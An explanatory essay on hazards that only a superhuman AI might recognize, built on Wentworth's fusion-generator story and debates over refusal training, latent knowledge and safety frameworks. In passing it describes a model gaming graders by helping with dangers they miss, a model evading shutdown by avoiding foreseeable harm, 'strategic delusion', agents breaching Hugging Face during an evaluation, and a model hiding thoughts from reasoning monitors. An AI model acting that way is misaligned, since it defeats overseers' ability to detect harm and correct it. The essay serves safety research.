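# Novel hazards that only a superhuman model could recognize

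## What a hazard that only a model can recognize would be

Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of dangers that people already understand. A novel hazard is a way to cause serious harm that no human expert has yet recognized. A model with more knowledge of physics or biology than any person might detect such a hazard in a design, a discovery or an ordinary request, even if everyone who examined it saw nothing wrong. Its developers could not have trained it on that particular danger, and they could not confirm its warning by examining the material themselves. People working on AI safety disagree about what developers should do about this.

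John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people want), illustrated the problem in a 2020 short story, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A few years in the future, the narrator asks GPT-N, an imagined later member of the GPT family of language models, for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage and able to power a house. The narrator builds it, finds that it works and puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. The narrator never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N's answer would have been yes, but nothing in the request called for that information. Because the plans are public, people will eventually work out how to do it, and then anyone will be able to build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

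In the post, the design works and spreads, and the danger comes to light only when nobody can withdraw the plans. That order of events is the useful part, though readers doubted the physics.

### Disguised dangers, new cases and novel hazards

A hazard is novel only if experts have not recognized it, so a danger that is new to the user but familiar to a specialist does not count. In Wentworth's example, the hazard stops being novel once somebody realizes that the generator can be turned into a bomb. GPT-N could have supplied that warning before the plans went online.

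Two other problems look similar. One is a known danger in disguise. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a dry engineering question that never hints at one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's own model o3 refused a request when the wording suggested bad intent, but answered the same request in full when it was worded neutrally. The neutral wording got past o3, but the researchers could easily see what the answer was good for.

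The other kind of novel hazard is a new case of a familiar type. Any investigator who reads next month's investment scam will recognize it as fraud, even though none has seen it before. Developers deal with such cases through a hazard taxonomy, a written list of harm categories that they use to label requests and outputs as safe or dangerous. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, has a widely reused taxonomy of twelve categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Such categories are broad enough to cover a scam that nobody has seen before. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), a paper on safety training that takes most of its categories from MLCommons, the entry for non-violent crimes includes phishing, burglary and the illegal wildlife trade.

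Unlike the scam, the fusion generator would not seem to fit any of the twelve headings, even to a reader who checked the plans against all of them. The list includes indiscriminate weapons, which covers the warhead, but the device in the narrator's garage is a domestic power plant, and nobody has recognized the step from power plant to warhead.

A rough test for a novel hazard is to show the complete output to the best specialists in the field, tell them truthfully what it is for, and see whether they object. They will object to the disguised weapon request and to the scam. If they approve the plans and the plans are dangerous, the hazard is novel. Wentworth's story does not quite pass this test, because nobody in it asked whether the plans were dangerous, and a weapons physicist might have been able to answer that within a week. The harder case is one where specialists check the design carefully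 and conclude that it is safe, and only the model recognizes the danger.

### What human labels can teach

Refusal training rewards a model for declining requests labeled harmful and for helping with the rest. A grader, either a person or another model, supplies the label or the reward. Yuan and colleagues describe the traditional form of this training as treating each request as safe or unsafe, and the model learns to comply fully or refuse outright.

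OpenAI's procedure shows where human judgement comes in. Every request in the safety data belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification that distinguishes safe outputs from unsafe ones. A reasoning model reads the request and the specification, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that can also see the specification discards the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and receives scores for them. For o3, the score depended on whether the model had refused correctly. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, which multiplies a score for keeping to the specification by a score for helpfulness, so that a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however useful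 it is.

Models do most of the grading, as in AILuminate, where people rate a small share of the responses to check the automatic evaluators. But the models grade against a specification based on what its writers were worried about.

The fusion request asks for cheap household electricity, which falls in no safety category. A grader who reads the plans finds a working generator and no violation, and gives full marks. If the model declines instead, the grader sees no danger, so the refusal looks like a mistake and loses reward. Under safe-completions, a refusal can still earn credit by being open about its reasons and arguing them well, but only if the grader can follow the argument. So when graders cannot see a hazard, refusal training rewards the model for handing over the plans.

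Along with the new scoring, OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that graders ask whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier, instead of whether the user wanted instructions. Because this question isn't limited to particular dangers, a sufficiently capable judge model could in principle apply it to a harm that the policy's writers never imagined, but nobody at OpenAI could then confirm that the judge was right.

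The people who write hazard taxonomies know that the taxonomies are incomplete. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) acknowledges that its thirteen categories, seven of which were tested in that version, do not cover every possible hazard, and Ghosh and colleagues left emerging risks to later versions. A hazard that no one has recognized has no labelled examples, and even some recognized hazards have few. The small safety classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) combines AILuminate's twelve hazards into seven classes, partly because some of them had too little public data to support a separate class.

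### Latent knowledge, honesty and truthfulness

If the labels cannot contain the warning, it has to come from the model and reach an overseer. The overseer is the person or group who must decide whether an output is acceptable, using whatever tools or AI help they have. In Wentworth's garage example, the overseer is a single enthusiast.

Latent knowledge is information that a model has worked out or represents internally but that its overseer cannot observe. The term comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. The report describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is about to tamper with the camera, the model has to account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but a person watching the picture sees a room in order. Eliciting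 latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report its latent knowledge honestly.

"Latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking the question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it in the sky. It stayed latent until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it through a telescope. Galle had an instrument that the others lacked, but a model can know more than its overseer even when both have the same data. In the paper's other example, a drone streams its laser scans to a human operator. The operator receives every point but can't interpret them, while the drone's software infers the shapes of the objects around it. A novel hazard in a published design is more like the drone example, because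 the overseer can read every line of the plans and still not see what follows from them.

When training a model, developers cannot give direct feedback on its answers about things hidden from them. Christiano and colleagues considered training the model on questions simple enough for people to answer with confidence, and hoping it would still answer honestly when the questions got harder. They described a case in which this fails, although they had thought it plausible at first glance.

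*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes honesty, which is saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which is saying what is true, and from being "undeluded", which is having only correct beliefs. A model that sincerely believes the generator is harmless, and tells the narrator so, is honest but wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction, using the terms dishonesty and incompetence, and cautions that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a system believes to be true.

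Neither property requires a model to speak. Evans and colleagues' proposed standard almost never requires a system to disclose a particular fact, and they point out that a system with no beliefs that made no statements would count as honest, truthful and undeluded. GPT-N told no lies either, so a warning requires more than honesty in this narrow sense. Either someone has to ask, or the model has to have learned to volunteer what the overseer would want to know.

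### Silence, neglect and error

The same disaster in the garage could have come about in three ways. GPT-N might have worked out that the generator could become a bomb and not mentioned it. Call that silence, whether the model was hiding the fact or merely had no reason to bring it up. Or GPT-N could have worked the danger out but never considered it, because the task was to produce power and nothing led it to think about weapons. That is neglect. Or it did consider the possibility and concluded, mistakenly, that the design was safe, which is error. (Error also runs the other way, when a model raises the alarm over a harmless design.)

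Wentworth's story reads most naturally as a case of silence, in which GPT-N already knew about the bomb and didn't mention it. But the text is also compatible with neglect, in which GPT-N would have worked on the problem only when asked. We learn only that it would have given the right answer if the narrator had asked. The difference matters in practice because a tool that searched the model's internal state for knowledge of the bomb would find it only in the first case.

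Honesty can fix silence about a known danger, but not neglect or error. A model that never thought about bombs can sincerely say it knows of no danger, and a mistaken model believes its own reassurance. In a comment on Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), leogao drew a closely related distinction, using human extinction instead of a garage bomb as the example. Solving ELK, leogao argued, helps when an AI realizes what its plan will lead to and does not care, but not when the AI has not realized it, whether through negligence or because the consequence was unforeseeable. ARC limited its target to straightforward questions whose answers are unambiguous and known to the model, which excludes neglect and error from the start.

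Even when a model recognizes a hazard and simply doesn't mention it, asking the model helps only under certain conditions. In the same exchange, Wentworth complained that organizations may never ask whether they will be happy with the outcome, that nobody knows how to train a model to answer such a question from its own picture of the world, and that overseers don't know which more specific questions to ask.

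Pressure on a model not to stay silent about a hazard could also push it toward the other two failures. If a model expects people to shut it down once they learn what its plan will do, leogao noted, it has an incentive to find plans whose harm it cannot foresee. Evans and colleagues raised a similar worry, which they called "strategic delusion." If training rewards both honesty and stating a falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Neither source supports its argument with an experiment, but the arguments are a reason not to try to fix the three failures separately.

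### The dispute

Some hold that hazard lists and capability thresholds written by people are enough for now, because experts already recognize the dangers that today's models pose. Wentworth and others reply that a system able to design things people cannot understand must itself judge whether those things are safe. ARC's researchers would first work out how to train a model to report what it knows, since its judgement protects nobody until then. A fourth group would use more AI to present the danger in a form that people can evaluate, either through critics rewarded for finding fault with a proposal or through a separate system that only predicts consequences.

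Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether models identify dangers before experts do or mostly repeat what experts have written. Another is whether honesty trained on questions people can check carries over to questions they cannot. A third is whether anyone today could act on a model's warning that a useful, popular and apparently harmless design must not go online, if no physicist could find the flaw.

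## The view that human-made hazard lists and thresholds are enough for now

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has published the fullest case for relying on human foresight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how the company plans to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, from causing incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. They argue that people can foresee the dangers of the next few generations of models, and will have time to extend the list of known dangers before more capable models arrive. They don't assume that people can list every danger.

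For most risks, Shah and colleagues would rather release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, because rules written too early often backfire. That policy fails when the first accident could be a catastrophe. Their example of anticipating the danger instead is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and ruled it out by theoretical analysis. This is a good precedent for human foresight because no one had ever seen such an accident, though the scientists were examining a device they had designed themselves.

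### From threat to threshold

DeepMind's procedure starts with threat modelling, in which staff work out concrete and plausible ways for someone to cause severe harm with a model's help. They ask who the attacker might be, what the model would have to do and how much damage would follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Meta's safety framework. Meta starts from an outcome, the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, then describes an attack that would produce it and the capabilities the attack would require.

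Evaluators then write tasks that test for those capabilities and set a threshold score. DeepMind argues that a model scoring below the threshold could not cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts access to vetted users and guards its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A red team then tries to get around these measures. The company also forecasts when its models will reach each threshold so it can prepare the safeguards in time.

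Every later step depends on the threat modelling, because a danger that nobody listed has no test, threshold or safeguard. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect most of their approach to carry over to new capabilities provided that threat modellers spot each danger before it does severe damage.

### Why new dangers might arrive gradually

They are optimistic because they assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities rise without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If so, threat modellers can extrapolate from current models to the next few generations, and needn't prepare for arbitrarily powerful systems. Releasing models step by step also helps, because users will probably discover a capability that the developer missed.

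Some of the evidence is historical. Grace and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, found several technologies that suddenly leapt ahead by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but they had to search widely to find them. The rest comes from language models. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that the model required. Owen's forecasts for broad benchmarks were off by up to 20 percentage points when he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power. Individual skills do sometimes appear abruptly, but Shah and colleagues say that performance almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling.

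The assumption does not require progress to be slow. If AI systems take over AI research, the inputs could grow so fast that years of progress fit into months, leaving people little time to notice anything. Shah and colleagues would respond by using AI to speed up safety research too. But AI systems would then be doing some of the threat modelling, so the hazard list would no longer be entirely human-made.

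A more basic problem is that gradual improvement in models' abilities doesn't guarantee gradual change in what their designs can do. A model's skill at designing reactors could improve by a few percent a year until, one year, it produces a cheap generator that can be turned into a bomb. The earlier, harmless designs might have given no warning. Users wouldn't be much help in finding the danger either, because they discover new capabilities by trying to get something useful done. The narrator in Wentworth's garage story got a generator that worked, and so had little reason to look for a danger.

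Shah and colleagues allow for sudden improvements as long as they are infrequent, not too large and confined to a narrow skill. They argue that a leap in one skill is tolerable because real-life tasks require many skills, and the model's weaker ones will hold it back. This argument is reasonable for a cyberattack, which a model would have to carry out from start to finish, but weaker for the fusion generator, since people would build and copy the device themselves once the model had supplied the plans.

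*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop report, makes this objection in general terms. It describes AI's failure modes as "difficult-to-enumerate" and says that they defy closed-world assumptions, under which engineers treat their list of possible failures as complete. It also warns that continuing improvements in AI can suddenly change how likely the listed risks are.

### What DeepMind leaves for later

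Shah and colleagues limit their plan to systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and explicitly leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work. Under limitations, they say the plan would be stronger if it also covered the possibility that AI scientists develop new technologies that favor attackers over defenders. That possibility is very close to a novel hazard as defined here, so the strongest defence of human foresight does not cover the hardest case.

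Deferring these risks is defensible, because safeguards are easier to design once researchers know how a capability arises, and Shah and colleagues expect to foresee the risks before they harm anyone. But general ability at the 99th percentile doesn't rule out superhuman ability in a single field. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, which they credit with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. A system could stay within the paper's limit and still know enough about one subject to recognize a danger that specialists in that subject would miss. Shah and colleagues do cover concepts that people can't easily understand unaided, but they rely on AI systems to help the overseers with these.

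The garage case also fits badly into the paper's division of risks. The narrator, who only wants electricity, isn't misusing the model. If GPT-N did not realize what the plans could lead to, the case is closest to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, in which an AI system causes harm unknowingly. They leave mistakes outside the paper's scope because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Their suggestions for AI mistakes include staged release, automatic checks on a system's actions and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Staged release would help with the generator only if someone recognized the danger during an early stage, and nobody would have known to keep AI out of the project because nobody would have known that the stakes were extreme.

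### Means, domains and outcomes

Developers write at least three kinds of hazard list. A list of means names particular tools or activities, such as the penetration testing and exploit generation that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, blocks in its widely available model. Other lists name whole domains. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers monitor two to four domains, usually drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A list of outcomes names the damage, such as mass casualties or a large economic loss.

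The AILuminate taxonomy mixes these kinds of category, since "indiscriminate weapons" names a means and privacy is closer to a domain. A category of any kind changes a model's behavior only after a grader applies it to a particular case, because the grader's label sets the reward for refusing or helping.

An outcome category such as "mass casualties" covers novel hazards but doesn't supply labelled examples of them. It includes every way of killing many people, even ways that nobody has imagined. However, a grader can label a particular case only after seeing how it might lead to mass casualties, and with a novel hazard, by definition, nobody has seen this.

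The same gap affects thresholds based on outcomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that developers set misuse thresholds by expected harm, estimated from the channels through which harm could occur and the conditions of a model's release. This would let regulators compare very different dangers on one scale. But an analyst calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding up the results, so a channel that nobody has thought of contributes nothing to the total, however deadly it is. Even for recognized biological risks, the proposal lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage, which are an important input.

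Domain lists handle unknown hazards better, because a grader only has to recognize the subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has classifiers that block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another Claude model, Opus 5, answers the blocked requests. Fable's block could still apply to a biology request that concealed a danger unknown to every biologist.

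That protection also blocks honest researchers, who can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Anthropic has also been narrowing the block. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. Testers can check that claim against the dangers they know about, but not whether the newly permitted requests include a danger nobody has recognized. A request for a domestic fusion generator would pass in any case, because it involves neither biology nor cybersecurity.

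### How a reward can punish the right answer

Suppose that a grader reads the request for the generator, sees nothing wrong and marks it safe. Under the simplest scoring rule, the model earns 1 for helping and 0 for refusing. If it helps with probability *p*, its average reward on this request is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The reward rises with *p* whether or not the model has noticed the danger, so training pushes *p* towards 1. A model that sees no danger and always helps already gets the full reward, so training doesn't change it, while a model that recognizes the bomb and declines gets 0 and is pushed to help next time.

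A defender of refusal training can reply that such requests are rare, and that a model learns its general habits from the far more numerous dangers that graders do recognize. Suppose a model suspects danger in 100 requests. Graders recognize 90 of the dangers and reward refusal, but they mark the other 10 requests safe and reward help. The model earns 90 points if it refuses all 100 requests and 10 if it helps with all of them. Training would favor caution whenever the model suspects danger, and the model might apply that caution to a hazard that no person has seen.

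The reply works only while the model can't predict which dangers its graders will recognize. A model that can predict this earns all 100 points by refusing the 90 they recognize and helping with the other 10. More capable models are likely to be better at this prediction, so the protection could weaken just as models become able to recognize more novel hazards. These numbers are invented, and experiments are needed to find out how far a real model would generalize its caution. But the example shows that a model can learn to refuse recognized dangers and still help with the others.

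### A screening list that missed redesigned proteins

Biologists have already seen a list of means fail in this way. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous proteins. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that this software could not reliably detect versions of those proteins that AI design tools had altered. The team worked with the software's suppliers on an update. Afterwards, the software caught, on average, about 97% of the altered versions that looked most likely to keep their original function.

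Both sides can cite this case. The screening depended on resemblance to known dangers, and AI tools produced sequences that no longer looked similar enough. But human researchers thought of the weakness, tested for it and got it largely fixed, which is how DeepMind's approach is supposed to work. However, this was a known danger in disguise, in the terms used earlier. The researchers knew what the software should have caught because the original proteins were known to be dangerous. They would not have that advantage with a novel hazard.

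### Thresholds that mention novel threats

The largest developers' policies also cover dangers that don't exist yet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, has a level called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at this level on September 1, 2026. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, released to a small group of vetted customers, and lists hundreds of previously unknown flaws that the model had helped to exploit.

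Those flaws are new, but security engineers have dealt with software flaws for decades and can confirm a new one by testing it. OpenAI could write a threshold for them because it knew what type of danger to expect. The Critical level therefore shows that people can anticipate new cases of a familiar type of danger, but it is much weaker evidence that they can anticipate a type nobody has named.

Anthropic's policy comes closer to the harder problem. It has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It later reached the same verdict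 on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August between the two verdicts, listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes, so the verdicts may not use exactly the same standard.

Mythos 5.2, the version released in November, also fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two demanding research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it tended to overstate the originality of minor variations on existing work.

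This is roughly what approximate continuity predicts. Each model came somewhat closer to the threshold than the last, and Anthropic had time to notice and keep its safeguards in place. The results also support the claim that today's models still need experts to tell them what is new. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have crossed the threshold, and he was not convinced that its method would give advance warning of a real step change.

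*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, points out that the assessment depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations and that Anthropic's most recent new automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. This dependence matters for novel hazards because if a model proposed something dangerous for reasons that no expert could follow, graders might well give it a low feasibility score, which would count as evidence of safety.

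CB-2 also concerns people who set out to build a weapon. A model well below this threshold could still give a well-meaning user a design with a danger that neither the user nor the model had checked for.

Developers are losing the simplest argument that a model is safe, which is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their evaluations. A developer that can't rule out such a risk has to show that its safeguards work, and safeguards work against the dangers people designed them for.

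### Who looks for unknown risks

If everything depends on threat modelling, developers should have a way to find threats that are not yet on their lists. Stelling and colleagues checked whether they do in an assessment at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

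One criterion is whether a framework commits the company to running a dedicated process before release to identify unknown risks that a model could create. The search can be for entirely new domains of risk or for new routes to harm within a familiar one. To score well, a company also has to say how much time, access and expertise the searchers get. Work by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the score and work by outsiders for 30%. A separate criterion covers the search for new risks after release and what the company does about any it finds.

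| Company | Finding unknown risks before release | Monitoring for novel risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% |

Even the three companies that scored above zero for the period before release described no process intended to discover new kinds of danger. Amazon and G42 indicated only that red-teaming might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA said only that it might test for "emerging risks." Meta scored much better for monitoring after release. Such monitoring would help with risks that appear gradually, but it would come too late for the fusion generator.

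DeepMind's score of zero for searching for unknown risks is the hardest result to reconcile with the view in this section. Shah and colleagues said their approach would succeed only if risks were spotted in time, but the framework through which DeepMind applies that approach made no commitment to search for unknown ones. The company scored 43% for covering recognized risks, second only to OpenAI's 63%, but just 13% for risk modelling, which includes working out in detail how a risk turns into harm.

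The scores measure only what companies promise in one type of document, and a company may do more in practice. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but received no credit because it hadn't committed to the practice in its framework. Stelling and colleagues also assessed an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In addition, SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. These limits don't make it likely that all twelve companies had a thorough process that they left out of their frameworks.

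OpenAI has changed its procedures since then. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By August, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

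A safety case depends on how well its developers searched for hazards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety engineers start by identifying hazards and keep managing them until the system goes out of service. In their view, the AI literature tends to focus on the decision to release, and to call a system safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Engineers trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. If a hazard is novel, the developer should expect to find nothing wrong, whether or not the design is dangerous.

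### A limit on the gap between models and people

People who favor thresholds could also limit overall capability instead of particular dangers. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on how far AI systems should be allowed to surpass people, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's report *OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow.

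Such a limit would not require a list of hazards, because if models never got far ahead of their overseers, there should be few dangers that only a model could recognize. But the lead is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score, together with other tests. A single overall score could hide a very large lead in one field, such as AlphaFold's in proteins.

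OpenAI acknowledges that such scores don't guarantee control, and its first condition for passing the initial threshold is that developers can monitor a system's behavior well enough. Part of that monitoring is reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. For example, OpenAI says a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Similarly, a monitor might catch GPT-N noting, halfway through the plans, that the generator would also make a bomb, but it would find nothing if GPT-N kept the thought out of its written reasoning or never had it.

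## The view that the model itself must judge what is dangerous

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth argued that an AI system able to solve problems too complicated for people must also check its own solutions for danger, because nobody else can. In his view, longer hazard lists would not be enough.

His argument starts from the fact that nobody can take back information once it is public. This is a problem for people who had hoped to make AI safer by limiting it to actions that people can undo. Even a system that only answers questions gives out information, and a system that gave out none would be of little use.

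Users can't reliably catch the danger first. Wentworth wrote that people don't fully understand what they want and can't work out every consequence of a change. When they misjudge one, they usually lose some money or time. But with a powerful AI, one person could make a large and permanent change to the world without knowing what to ask about it beforehand.

A developer could restrict the model to work that people understand, but this would remove most of the benefit along with the danger. The main reason to build a powerful AI is to use it on systems that are too complicated for people, and people are most likely to miss the dangers in those systems. Wentworth concluded that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions.

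This conclusion applies even to tool AI, which does what its operator asks and has no goals of its own. Wentworth compared it to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. An adult can see what a saw might do to a hand, but a person using a very powerful AI is more like a two-year-old playing on the saw. Some saws stop the blade when it touches skin, and Wentworth wanted AI systems to have similar built-in protection.

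The saw is easier to make safe because its designers knew that the danger was a blade touching skin and could build a sensor for it. GPT-N's designers can't build a sensor for a danger they have never thought of. Wentworth accepted that designers would still have to ask some of the right questions in advance, but thought this much better than needing every user to ask them every time. For the questions designers didn't ask, he wanted the model to have its own picture of what people want and to fit its solutions to it.

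### Whether people can manage for a while

Rohin Shah, who was later first author on DeepMind's safety plan, initially thought Wentworth's point was too obvious to be worth making. He commented on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* that nothing is inherently safe, and that people who favor tool AI usually claim only that it wouldn't work against its users.

Wentworth answered with a story about an airplane, possibly the B-52, with identical, side-by-side levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He argued that if safety depends on the operator, every use is another chance for error and some uses will go wrong, whereas a designer who solves the problem takes that chance only once.

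Shah replied that the number of rolls could shrink. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and saw no reason they couldn't keep falling towards zero. Programmers already use software tools to find mistakes they would miss, and AI could help in the same way. He agreed that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought this might not happen until well after advanced AI arrives.

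Some invented numbers show how much depends on the rate of learning. Suppose that people face *n* dangerous designs in the first year, that the number falls to a fraction *r* of the previous year's each year, and that each design has a probability *q* of causing a disaster. The total number of dangerous designs, over all time, is *n*/(1 − *r*), so the chance of never having a disaster is

(1 − *q*)^(*n*/(1 − *r*)).

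If each design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, and the number of new designs starts at 1,000 a year and halves every year, people face 2,000 designs in total and have about an 82% chance of avoiding disaster. If the number stays at 1,000 a year, their chance of avoiding disaster for 50 years is below 1%.

Shah's hope therefore depends on people learning faster than powerful AI spreads. Learning from accidents would come too late for the fusion generator. But Wentworth also makes his side look too strong by counting only a single roll of the dice. A saw's sensor does the same job every time, whereas GPT-N would have to judge each new design and could get any of them wrong. Self-checking might improve the odds for each design, but every new one would still carry some risk.

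Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, raised a narrower objection: the levers caused accidents because they were close together, and it isn't clear that a useful request to an AI is close to a disastrous one. Wentworth offered a messier comparison, a cockpit full of switches and dials in which the usual way to extend the flaps also retracts the landing gear, but only when another switch is in the wrong position and it is between four and five on a Thursday. People would write down the instructions long before anyone discovered the exception. This explains how a danger could stay hidden in a popular design, but not how often that would happen.

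### Whether better inventors would be enough

Steven Byrnes, who discusses the safety of brain-like AGI in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, asked Wentworth in a later exchange whether GPT-N mattered to the story at all. A person who spent years designing the generator unaided might also forget to ask about bombs. In that case, Byrnes suggested, society could reduce the risk by ordinary means, such as red teams, structured interviews, and mandatory courses that teach inventors to brainstorm unexpected consequences. People would still miss some dangers, but so would any AI, because no AI will be omniscient.

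Wentworth agreed that the story didn't really depend on GPT-N. His main point was that a system's ability to notice subtle problems should grow with its ability to build things. If it can design machines far beyond what people know how to reason about, it must be equally superhuman at judging whether those machines will do what people intend.

Byrnes's courses would probably have prevented the disaster in the garage, because any graduate would know to ask whether an invention could become a weapon, and GPT-N would have given a true answer. The courses would help less if the danger were a kind no course mentions, or if the model's answer were wrong and no inventor could tell. Wentworth's argument is more convincing for those cases than for his own story.

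Byrnes also wondered whether catastrophic stupidity would become less of a problem as AI systems became smarter, especially if developers gave them a cautious temperament. Wentworth answered that the narrator's mistake was failing to ask about the world, not being unsure of his values. An AI therefore has to use human values without copying the rest of human reasoning. Byrnes doubted that values could be separated from the rest of reasoning so easily, since deciding whether one cares about something seemed to him to involve the same mental activities as making sense of a confusing topic. Wentworth expected them to be separable, but only weakly.

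A model that learns about danger by imitating people may also learn their oversights. In the comments on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Donald Hobson imagined that every easy design for a fusion reactor could be turned into a bomb, and that 99% of the people who invent one realize this and keep quiet, while the other 1% publish. A model trained to predict text would then write the article of an inventor who missed the danger, because the cautious inventors left nothing for it to learn from. The percentages are hypothetical, and developers now also train models in other ways, but the example shows how published work could overrepresent people who overlooked a hazard.

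### Helping only people who understand

The commenter abramdemski agreed with Wentworth and proposed "consent-based helpfulness", in which the system would help only if it believed that the user wanted something and understood what it would lead to. If the narrator asked for the generator, the system would keep talking to him until it was clear that he understood and approved of the consequences for society.

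He preferred this to an AI that infers people's values and acts on them. Such a system might infer that the narrator wouldn't want garage power if it also made garage warheads possible. But it could also learn approximately right values and pursue them too far, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the person it was meant to serve.

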